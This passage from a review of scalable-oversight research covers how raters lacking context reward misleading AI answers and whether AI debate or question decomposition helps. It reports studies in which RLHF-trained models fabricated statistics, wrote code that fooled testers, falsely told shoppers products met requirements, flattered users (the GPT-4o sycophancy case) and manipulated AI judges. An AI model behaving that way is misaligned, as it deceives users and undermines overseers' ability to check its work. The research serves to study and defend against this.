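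A developer can't list all the features that people care about, let alone what each rater believes about them. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model's internal representations instead. The model would process the full record to represent what happened, and only the material shown to the rater to represent what the rater believes.

This approach is more promising when the rater lacks context than when the rater lacks skill. If the record of later deaths is absent, even a very capable model can't recover it, so it is as uninformed as the rater. If the rater has all the material but can't follow it, the model will understand it too well to stand in for the rater. Lang and Forré propose asking the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it, but they call this part of the proposal speculative and ran no experiments.

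### Raters who have the text but not the time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder to detect. They used small models, now well out of date, with about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers asked people to judge output from before and after RLHF without telling them which was which.

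For the questions, 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own examples. The researchers used two rewards to train the question-answering model. One imitated people's judgments of answers to the same kind of question, and the other came from users' general preferences between chatbots.

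| Task and training reward | Rise in approval of all outputs | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. People used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they had not become careless. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing statistics and quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few tests people tried. In one case, people found nothing wrong when they tested a program that passed only 27% of the full set of tests.

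These results show a growing gap between apparent and true performance, as the theory predicts, but they don't isolate the effect of missing context. People had the context but lacked the time to use it, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Some may also have lacked the skill to spot a subtle fallacy or a rare programming error. The time limits applied only when people tested the models. The task-specific reward came from people who judged without a limit, so hurried verdicts can't explain what the model trained with that reward learned.

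The programming task comes closer to a test of a partial view. Software rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. When models were rewarded for true correctness instead, they became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. So the incomplete reward was probably an important cause of the misleading mistakes, although it only simulated human raters.

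### Ratings before and after the outcome

A cleaner test changes one fact that the rater knows and keeps the rest the same. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of product features that the shopper could not. A shopper who needed an 8K television had to ask the chatbot which ones were 8K, decide whether to buy, and rate the service.

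The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given before the shopper learned whether the product met the requirement, and another on hindsight ratings, given afterward. A larger language model played the shoppers and supplied all the training ratings, with 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. The researchers scored the chatbot's real usefulness as −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with the full point for the cheapest.

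Training on immediate ratings raised the simulated shoppers' satisfaction but pushed usefulness below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way said that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while the version trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did. Hindsight training raised both usefulness and satisfaction, and the two matched more closely when the judge received more information about the outcome. Immediate ratings also made the chatbot less useful when the researchers repeated the training with restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses.

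Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about the same before they knew the outcome, so their immediate ratings didn't show that one was much worse. The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is good evidence that missing context changes human verdicts. The same people rated the same conversation twice, and in between, buyers learned only whether the product met the requirement, which takes no special skill or extra reading to understand. Some of the drop may reflect annoyance at a bad purchase, but the bad advice led to that purchase.

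The training results also isolate the effect of missing context, because the same AI judge produced both kinds of rating. But the training used no human ratings. The study shows that people give misleading verdicts without seeing the outcome, and that a chatbot trained on such verdicts from an AI judge learns to mislead people. It doesn't show how strong the effect would be if humans had given all the ratings.

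The shopping experiment also differs from the installation example in where the rater's information comes from. Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, as with an automatic log. In the shop, the chatbot tells the rater what the products are like, so training can reward it for raising false hopes. Hindsight removes this reward because the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation of the outcome would help, as long as the chatbot's words can't influence it. A developer would then not have to wait for real customers to make bad purchases.

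### Thumbs up for a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

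Missing context may be part of the explanation. Someone who gives a thumbs up to advice about quitting a job hasn't yet seen what happens if they follow it. But people also enjoy being agreed with, and might have approved of the flattery even if they had known the consequences. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it called its account an early assessment. The case shows that user ratings can push a widely used model in a harmful direction, but not how much the missing context contributed.

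OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness as the training reward. The company gave the update to a small number of users, and their thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage looked good. In Lang and colleagues' terms, such a test measures J_obs, which training on user ratings improves, so a good result couldn't show whether J had also improved. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent much longer with the model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

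## Does a debate between AIs give the judge the missing context?

An AI that answers alone has no reason to mention a fact that would make its answer look worse, and a person who doesn't know the fact exists can't ask for it. Debate adds a second AI that can win by pointing out what the first one left out.

### How a debate works

In the version of debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs, usually copies of the same model, defend different answers to a question. They take turns making short statements, which can give reasons, attack the opponent's or warn the judge about something easy to overlook. A human judge reads the transcript and picks the winner. Since one debater's win is the other's loss, developers can train AIs to debate much as they train them to play Go. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy, because a liar faces an equally able opponent who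 gains by exposing the lie.

Suppose the question is whether "the drug halved deaths" is accurate. One debater cites the table, and the other replies that the table leaves out deaths after discharge. A judge who had never wondered what the deaths column covered now knows to look up its definition.

The judge can see when a debater fails to rebut a claim, and that failure can also be evidence that the claim is true. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the opposing debater finds a convincing rebuttal to 90% of false claims and to no true ones. If no rebuttal appears, the odds that the claim is true rise to 10 to 1, or 91%. If the debater can rebut only half of false claims, the odds rise to just 2 to 1, or 67%.

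The debaters' silence can mislead the judge if both omit the same fact. Copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge, so if neither has seen the follow-up data, neither can mention the later deaths. Debaters may also omit a fact they both know because it hurts both their cases. If one argues that the drug halved deaths and the other that it cut them by a quarter, neither has much to gain by revealing that it cut them by only a tenth once later deaths are included. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the experiments so far, describes the choice between two wrong answers as a relatively unexplored problem.

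### The vacation example

Irving and Askell illustrate debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* with an AI assistant that helps someone decide where to go on vacation. The person has some preferences but knows little about the destinations. Two debaters, Red and Blue, propose Alaska and Bali respectively. If the person could choose reliably at this point, the debate could stop, and direct questioning would have been enough.

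Red then objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The person had not thought of this, and it seems to settle the matter in favour of Alaska. Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red has no answer, so Blue wins and the person goes to Bali. Someone who heard only Red's objection would have chosen Alaska because of a problem that was easy to solve.

Red could instead have said that Bali is too hot, and Blue could have replied that the person prefers too hot to too cold. Red could then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but would still have lost when Blue pointed out that it is January.

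The possible debates form a tree, and the person hears only one path through it. If Red is good at predicting which arguments will win, it will have chosen its strongest path, so its defeat is evidence that it would have lost on the others too. A short debate can therefore replace a discussion of every advantage and drawback of both places. The inference fails if Red overlooked its best argument. For example, if the hotels in Bali were full and Red didn't mention it, the person would choose Bali with unjustified confidence.

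Both debaters also need to know that the person has no passport yet and likes heat. *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that debaters need to understand a user's values to know which arguments are relevant, and that values differ between users. Debate can bring out evidence that the AIs have and the judge lacks, but it can't supply facts about the user that only the user knows.

### What a debate needs

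For debate to improve on direct questioning, the debaters must know something relevant that the judge doesn't, and the judge must be able to check some of the facts. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin flip that both debaters have seen and the judge has not. If one says heads and the other says tails, no argument can help the judge decide.

A judge may need to check very little if the debaters can narrow down their disagreement. Irving and Askell built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it has to decide which animal it shows. Each player may reveal one pixel at the end, so the honest player tries to narrow the dispute until a single pixel can settle it. In one game, the honest player marked a long, floppy ear, and the liar said part of it was a cat's pointed ear. The honest player replied that if this were true, part of the head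 would be in a spot where the photograph shows brick. Honest players won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell doubted that this would carry over to AIs, because people find it hard to invent details quickly. A judge could expose a human liar by asking both players to list as many details as possible in 15 seconds.

The judge must also draw the right conclusion from what the debaters bring up. Irving and Askell suggest that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look benefits from an honest debater who shows them, but a judge who accepts whatever confirms their opinion rewards debaters for confirming it, and training then makes debaters do so more. Debate would therefore help judges above some threshold of ability and make those below it worse. Irving and Askell offer the threshold only as an intuition, and add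 that it could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. In one of their own trial debates between experts, the judge picked the liar after misunderstanding the question.

### Judges who could not read the story

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers chose short stories and the harder questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but right with unlimited time. The debaters can read the whole story, while the judge has limited or no access to it.

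The first results were negative. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed 16 judges a written argument for each of two answers to a question about a story, with supporting quotes, and then a counter-argument to each. Judges could also consult the story, but had at most five minutes per judgment. For comparison, they also judged questions with the story and the quotes but no arguments. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the first arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant. An earlier study by the same group, with one round of arguments, also found that the arguments didn't help, though the quotes did.

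Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, withheld the story from the judge. Nineteen people, including 12 from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters argued for opposite answers in statements of up to 750 characters, a third of which could be verified quotes from the story. After each round, judges could ask questions, gave their probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. Each extra round slightly lowered their score.

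Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is wrong half the time. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where an expert tries to win a non-expert's approval for a false answer. They also ran both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a stronger AI, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used a model to select the most persuasive one. The debates lasted three rounds, and software marked which quotes were genuine. The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

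| Experiment | Experts | Judges | Direct questioning | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In 91% of debates in the 2023 experiment, judges began with a probability between 45% and 55%, so without help they would have done little better than a coin toss. In an earlier study, people who could read the story answered similar questions correctly about 89% of the time, so a debate gave Khan's judges most of the accuracy they would have gained by reading it. Yet Michael's human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Debate worked because the debaters found the few relevant lines, and a rater with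 a forty-page trial report needs the same help.

Some of the comparisons in the table are imperfect. Michael and colleagues added consultancy several months after starting to collect debates, and the participants changed over time. Khan and colleagues used a different set of 24 questions when they questioned people directly. But debate also beat consultancy in all of Khan's earlier trials that compared the two, which used other questions and settings, so its lead is unlikely to be due to the particular questions in the final set of 47.

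### What the judge learns from quotes

Khan and colleagues tested which part of the debate helped, using a language model as the judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote the story, least accurate when they could only argue, and in between when they could do both. Parrish and colleagues had found the same pattern in people, who benefited from quotes but not from arguments. A debater who can't produce evidence can make up a consistent account, and a judge without the text can't tell. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their findings to debates in which the judge can verify the evidence.

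A genuine quote can mislead. One of Parrish's questions is about an alien ship whose main concern is to deliver its passengers unharmed, and the two possible answers are that it will deliver them to its masters or to bounty hunters. Both debaters quoted the same passage, in which the ship fears that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The debater arguing for the false answer added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The passage fits both answers, so it should not have made either one more likely. A later quote, which the debater arguing for the true answer had to find, made that answer much more likely. In it, the ship explains that its masters want to question and examine the passengers.

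Failure to find such quotes was the most common reason for wrong verdicts in debates. The correct debater used evidence poorly in 67% of the wrong verdicts in Khan's debates and 46% of those in Michael's debates between people. In consultancy, the equivalent problem was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of an expert arguing for the wrong answer, which happened in 74% of Khan's wrong verdicts and 52% of Michael's. Missing context still caused many of the errors in debates, but there were fewer errors than in consultancy, and a more skilful honest debater could have prevented many of them.

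Letting the judge check a few facts independently doesn't always help. In a small experiment, two copies of a language model debated questions about invented countries, and another copy judged. The dishonest debater won 1.9% of the debates when the judge could check nothing. When the judge could ask another model whether the source text supported one statement, the dishonest debater won 8.8%, and with two checks it won 9.4%. Its win rate fell to 5.3% with five checks and to zero with 20, though the last figure comes from only 39 debates.

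Some of the checks gave wrong answers. In one case, the honest debater said that one party paid a penalty "without dispute", and the checking model called this false, although the text just didn't mention a dispute. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater on the main question. People might choose better facts to check, but the experiment did not test this.

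### Why the early results differ

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why debate helped their judges but not Parrish's. Their debates had no fixed length, so a dishonest debater always had to expect another reply. Their judges could ask questions and had no access to the story, whereas Parrish's judges may have learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments.

Khan's results make the first two explanations less likely. Human judges were just as accurate when they read a finished debate as when they could intervene. Language model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, although people might benefit more from a longer exchange. Judges had no access to the story in Khan's and Michael's successful experiments, but they had some in Parrish's. Parrish's comparison condition also included the quotes, so the experiment tested only whether adding arguments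 to the quotes helps.

Debate with GPT-4 probably gave no advantage in 2023 because GPT-4 was a weak debater. Human debaters supplied 362 characters of new quotes per round on average, while GPT-4 supplied 127 and often repeated quotes it had already used. GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for one, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. Consultancy therefore looked safer with GPT-4 than it would with a more persuasive AI.

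### Does the benefit depend on missing text?

If debate works mainly by supplying missing context, it should help less when the judge already has all the material. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate, consultancy and direct questioning on nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. All the judges were language models, most of them weaker than the debaters.

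On questions with a hidden article, debate beat direct questioning for every judge except the weakest. On text questions where nothing was hidden, debate helped one judge, made no significant difference to another, and made the other two less accurate. It also made no significant difference on questions with images, which the judge could see. Debate beat consultancy on every type of question, but this shows only that two opposing advocates are safer than one who is wrong half the time.

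The pattern fits the idea that debate mainly supplies missing context. But these judges are now old and weak models, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that their training prepared them to answer questions rather than judge debates. Every judge, including the weakest, was most accurate when it could read the article itself. So a developer who can show a rater the right page of the trial report should do that. Debate is more useful if the report is too long to read, or if nobody knows in advance which page matters.

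Kenton and colleagues also tested a more realistic form of consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it believes. On questions with a hidden article, it chose the correct answer 88% of the time. Judges were then more accurate overall with consultancy than with debate, because the AI they trusted was usually right. But when the AI chose the wrong answer, judges noticed the error much more often in a debate. A user who wants a quick answer might reasonably prefer consultancy, but a developer who trains the AI on the judges' verdicts has more reason to prefer debate, since approving wrong answers teaches the AI to give them.

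### A critic's first message

Debate can also help a judge who has all the material but hasn't noticed the important part. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI solve a programming or logic problem. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker AI saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first AI defended its solution without a critic.

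The researchers tested five pairs of models and scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs, although one gain shrank to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. It made no significant difference in the other two pairs. When the critic helped, it was mainly by getting judges to approve fewer wrong solutions.

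*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a program that had to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, to match a requested total. Each point counts as one plus the number of points below it, and the total is the sum of these counts. With three points, the smallest possible total is five, but the program would accept a request for three. A judge without a critic tried the examples supplied with the problem, found nothing wrong and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the minimum and gave the failing request, the judge checked it and rejected the program.

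This judge lacked the result of a test it hadn't thought of, though nobody had hidden anything from it. The people who tested an AI's billing code without trying a refund were in the same position. The critic replaced the hard question of whether the whole program was correct with an easy one about three points.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals hardly changed the judges' scores, and in the three successful pairs, the verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time. One critique costs much less to run than a full debate and would also leave a human judge with less to read.

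A correct critique is not enough if the judge doesn't check it. In another programming problem, the critic correctly objected that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge included zero in its table of tests, but wrongly wrote that the program had a special rule for this case and approved the program with high confidence. In that pair of models, judges who reached a correct verdict had done their own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Judges with a critic summarised its remarks as if they were testimony.

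Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and the judge checks what the critic reports. This gives some support to the threshold idea, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs also contained the most capable models. The researchers suggest testing both conditions on a small set of problems with known answers before using a critic to train an AI.

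### Judges who already have an opinion

People who judge claims about health or technology often start with a view about the answer, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged the truth of specific claims before and after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o, which had access to relevant sources and cited them. Each condition had 448 sessions.

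Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both judges with mainstream views and sceptics. Consultancy lowered accuracy by about seven points among judges with mainstream views and raised it by five among sceptics. Among sceptics, the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

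The consultant persuaded people whether it was right or wrong. When it argued against a judge's first answer, 75% of judges changed their minds if that answer was wrong, and 51% did if it was right. Debate made mainstream judges less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, which happened in 9% of their debate sessions compared with 23% for consultancy. Hearing both sides also kept judges' confidence closer to their accuracy, although very confident judges were still overconfident.

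A newer experiment with stronger debaters gives weaker evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters relied on the model's own knowledge and had no hidden text to quote. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

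The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but those judges had more room to improve because they started below the 50% expected from guessing. They also finished far below the 88% of Khan's judges. This may be partly because Khan's judges could rely on verified quotes, though the topics and people also differed. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but according to their own test, a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

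Language models gained less from the debates than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Both models answered most questions correctly before the debates, so the debaters had little context to add.

### What training might change

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers prompted existing models to debate instead of training them to win. Training might make a debater better at finding the decisive fact or at distracting the judge from it. Khan and colleagues imitated training by selecting more persuasive arguments. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, because persuasive debaters gained more when they argued for the truth. This trend was much weaker in Kenton's wider range of questions. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*,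 a later project that trained debaters also found that judges became more accurate as the debaters improved.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one AI answered a question, a second criticised the answer, and in some versions the first replied. The judge, also an AI, provided the training reward. The reply helped most when the judge was weak, and made a weakened judge nearly as accurate as an ordinary judge that saw no reply. But the answering AI learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against its critic. Replies may therefore help more in training than Elasky's test of finished models suggests, but they may also give debaters more opportunity to manipulate the judge.

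A debater could also learn to hide a flaw in a long argument. Barnes and Christiano noticed this problem in debates between people about physics, and called such arguments obfuscated. The dishonest debater gives an argument with many steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can say which step is wrong, so the honest debater can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the judge can't tell whether the argument is flawed.

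Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their debates, perhaps because their debaters could quote the story and the judge could ask for clarification. It would be more serious in a dispute about a complicated statistical model of the drug trial, where no single line of the report could settle it. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who can't follow an argument should report a probability near 50%, so that neither side clearly wins. This avoids rewarding a hidden error, but only if judges recognise that they haven't understood, and the judges in their study were overconfident when they felt most certain.

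## Does splitting a hard question into smaller ones help?

Unlike debate, which leaves one judge to decide the whole question, decomposition splits the question into parts. If a forty-page trial report is too long for one rater, a developer can ask several short questions about it and attach to each one the page it depends on. The developer hopes that people can answer each question reliably, and that the answers combine into a verdict that no single rater had time to reach.

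### The steps on a short example

To check the earlier sentence "the drug halved deaths", the developer or an AI first splits the question of its accuracy into three parts: how many patients in each group died in hospital, how many died after discharge, and whether the totals support the sentence. The developer or AI then makes each part self-contained. For example, "How many died?" becomes "How many of the 500 patients on the drug, and of the 500 on the placebo, died in hospital?", with the hospital table attached. One rater reads that table and answers 20 and 40, and another reads the follow-up page and answers 25 and 10. A third rater adds these up to 45 deaths on the drug and 50 on the placebo, and rejects the sentence.

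Nobody read the whole report, but the verdict is right because of how the developer split the question. Suppose the parts had instead been "20 patients on the drug died", "40 patients on the placebo died" and "20 is half of 40". Raters with the hospital table would have confirmed all three within a minute, and the developer would have approved a misleading sentence. So the person splitting the question must already suspect that later deaths matter, which is context the raters lack.

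Smaller parts are quicker to judge but more likely to lose context they need. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. One existing method splits this into separate facts, including the bare claim that France has 64.5 million people, which a rater with a figure for the whole country would mark false. Another method keeps the sentence whole, so a wrong year makes the entire claim false. Liu and colleagues keep the date and the exclusion attached to the main fact but score each separately. On 157 AI-written biographies, their scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of the other two methods. With their main model, the average error was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.085 and 0.090.

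### Splitting the question without splitting the evidence

Questions that list their requirements suit decomposition because the wording shows what has to be checked. For example, a search question might ask for a person who meets five requirements, and a wrong answer can meet four of them. *FineVerify* (2026) tested an AI system that checks each requirement separately. Human reviewers found that all 30 splits sampled from one model kept the original requirements, and they agreed with about 96% of the verdicts on the parts.

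Claims in ordinary text are harder to split cleanly. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made an AI's verdicts worse, mainly because some questions strayed from the central fact.

Another option is to divide the questions and leave the evidence whole. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) had AI judges grade an attempt to replicate a research paper against 116 criteria. Every judge saw the complete attempt. The researchers measured agreement with expert grades by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A single judge grading all 116 criteria at once reached 0.60, and giving it more computation made no difference. When several runs of the same model each graded a smaller group of criteria, agreement rose to 0.79.

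In a further comparison, judging 32 criteria at a time scored 0.86, while judging one at a time scored 0.73 and used about 23 times as much input. On 187 reports of clinical trials, each with 22 questions about possible bias, splitting improved a weaker model's answers but not those of two stronger ones.

People may also lose track of long checklists, but the study tested only AI judges, which can reread a document quickly. If ten human raters each need the full 40-page trial report to answer a few questions, they read 400 pages in total. Developers who use human raters therefore usually have to split the evidence as well as the question, which can leave each rater answering a question in isolation.

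One way around this is to split by expertise, so that each rater brings part of the context. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider multiple-choice questions that no single specialist can answer. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but can say that it isn't a heart disease. The developer sends each question to a randomly chosen specialist, who either confirms the option in their own field or rules it out. If there are K options, and the AI avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of cases, its accuracy is

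accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

When each question has four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time is right about 70% of the time. Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the correct one, so at that accuracy the developer needs nearly four times as many answers for an equally precise estimate. The method measures average accuracy over many questions, so it can't show whether the AI's diagnosis of a particular patient is right.

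### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought, the research group mentioned earlier, ran the most direct test with people in 2020. The experiment tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge the whole argument. William Saunders and colleagues describe it in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument tree for the claim, with subclaims to support it and short quotes from the review to support each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, could add quotes that undermined any step. Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotes and said how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and said how likely it was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged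 each step, and Ought counted a claim as true only if every step in its tree passed.

The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. With the full trees, the best accuracy Ought reported was 69%, with judges approving one of the 25 false claims and 10 of the 24 true ones.

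A rule that every step must pass is likely to reject true claims. If a true claim rests on four sound steps, and judges independently approve each one 80% of the time, the claim passes only 41% of the time. True claims with longer arguments would pass even less often unless the judges became more reliable.

The 69% is also a favorable figure, because Ought chose the settings behind it after seeing the data. These settings were how to merge several people's estimates for a step and how high the merged estimate had to be. A different reasonable choice gave 59%. The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Trees with subclaims did not clearly beat simpler ones that had only quotes, so the experiment doesn't show that splitting an argument further helps. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and built the trees, and they chose claims that suited trees of this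 size.

### Why a short quote can be hard to undo

The mistakes are more informative than the accuracy figure. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these lines may well picture teenagers. But the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, as the rest of the review makes fairly clear. For example, it mentions that one of them is a college graduate.

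Ought describes a pattern in which the claim looks more than 60% likely given the quote alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. The rest of the review therefore lowers the odds of the claim by a factor of at least 13, but the opposing expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal. In some cases a 300-character quote would have been enough. In others, the relevant hints were scattered through a review of about 5,000 characters, and no short passage could overcome the first impression.

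A small question can favour whichever side has more quotable evidence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), on automated fact-checking, has a category for evidence that supports a claim when read alone but not once the context is known. Reading evidence in isolation can also make a true claim look unsupported. In one film review, a paragraph conveyed admiration by describing the film's scenes at length, and no single sentence in it would have persuaded a judge that the reviewer liked the film.

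In other errors, the subclaims were supported but the main claim did not follow from them. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the error, and the opposing expert could not point it out because rebuttals had to be quotes, not explanations of why the claim did not follow. Ought proposed allowing rebuttals in the expert's own words, which would bring the method closer to a debate.

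### Rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone

A developer can also try to add the missing context to the sentence. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) sets two conditions for a good rewrite. A reader must be able to understand the new sentence without the surrounding text, and it must be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original was in its context. For example, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" can stand alone once the rewriter replaces "Their" with "Croatia's" and adds that the competition was the football World Cup.

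In a large sample of Wikipedia sentences, about 30% could stand alone as written, and a little over 60% could after small edits. Annotators judged that the remaining 10% or so could not be made to stand alone, often because they were part of a story or depended heavily on the sentences before them. Each sentence took an annotator four minutes on average, far longer than many raters spend on a verdict. The researchers chose Wikipedia because its sentences are easy to edit in this way. News and fiction were substantially harder in a pilot study. Medical and mathematical articles on Wikipedia were also substantially harder, which suggests that trial reports would be too.

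A rewrite can lose what a sentence implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the answer "their best result was reaching the final" implies no. Choi and colleagues deliberately require a rewrite to keep only the literal meaning. In the drug example, a careful rewrite would be "In the trial, half as many patients died in hospital on the drug as on the placebo." A rater should approve this, because it is true. But the user who asked about an elderly relative at home may have taken the original sentence as a yes, and the rater can no longer see that the user asked a question. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns that implied meaning can be lost whenever a claim is split or formalised, and found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a split will preserve even the literal truth.

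A rewrite can also add too little context or too much. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) discuss an AI's text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, which claims that "she" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a page about another Ann Jansson may seem to confirm the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents the mix-up. Adding her date of birth and club as well would make the claim hard to confirm, because few sources mention all of these details.

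Researchers tested several ways of rewriting claims to add context, using 726 claims about people who share a name. An automated checker reached the right verdict from the right person's page 69% of the time without rewriting and 73% to 76% of the time with it. With the best method, the checker still recognised only 39% of the unsupported claims. In a separate test, between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewrites included unnecessary detail that could make a true claim fail the check. For example, one rewrite changed "the album" to "the compilation album" in a claim that it was released in 2018, which fails if the source gives the year but doesn't call the album a compilation.

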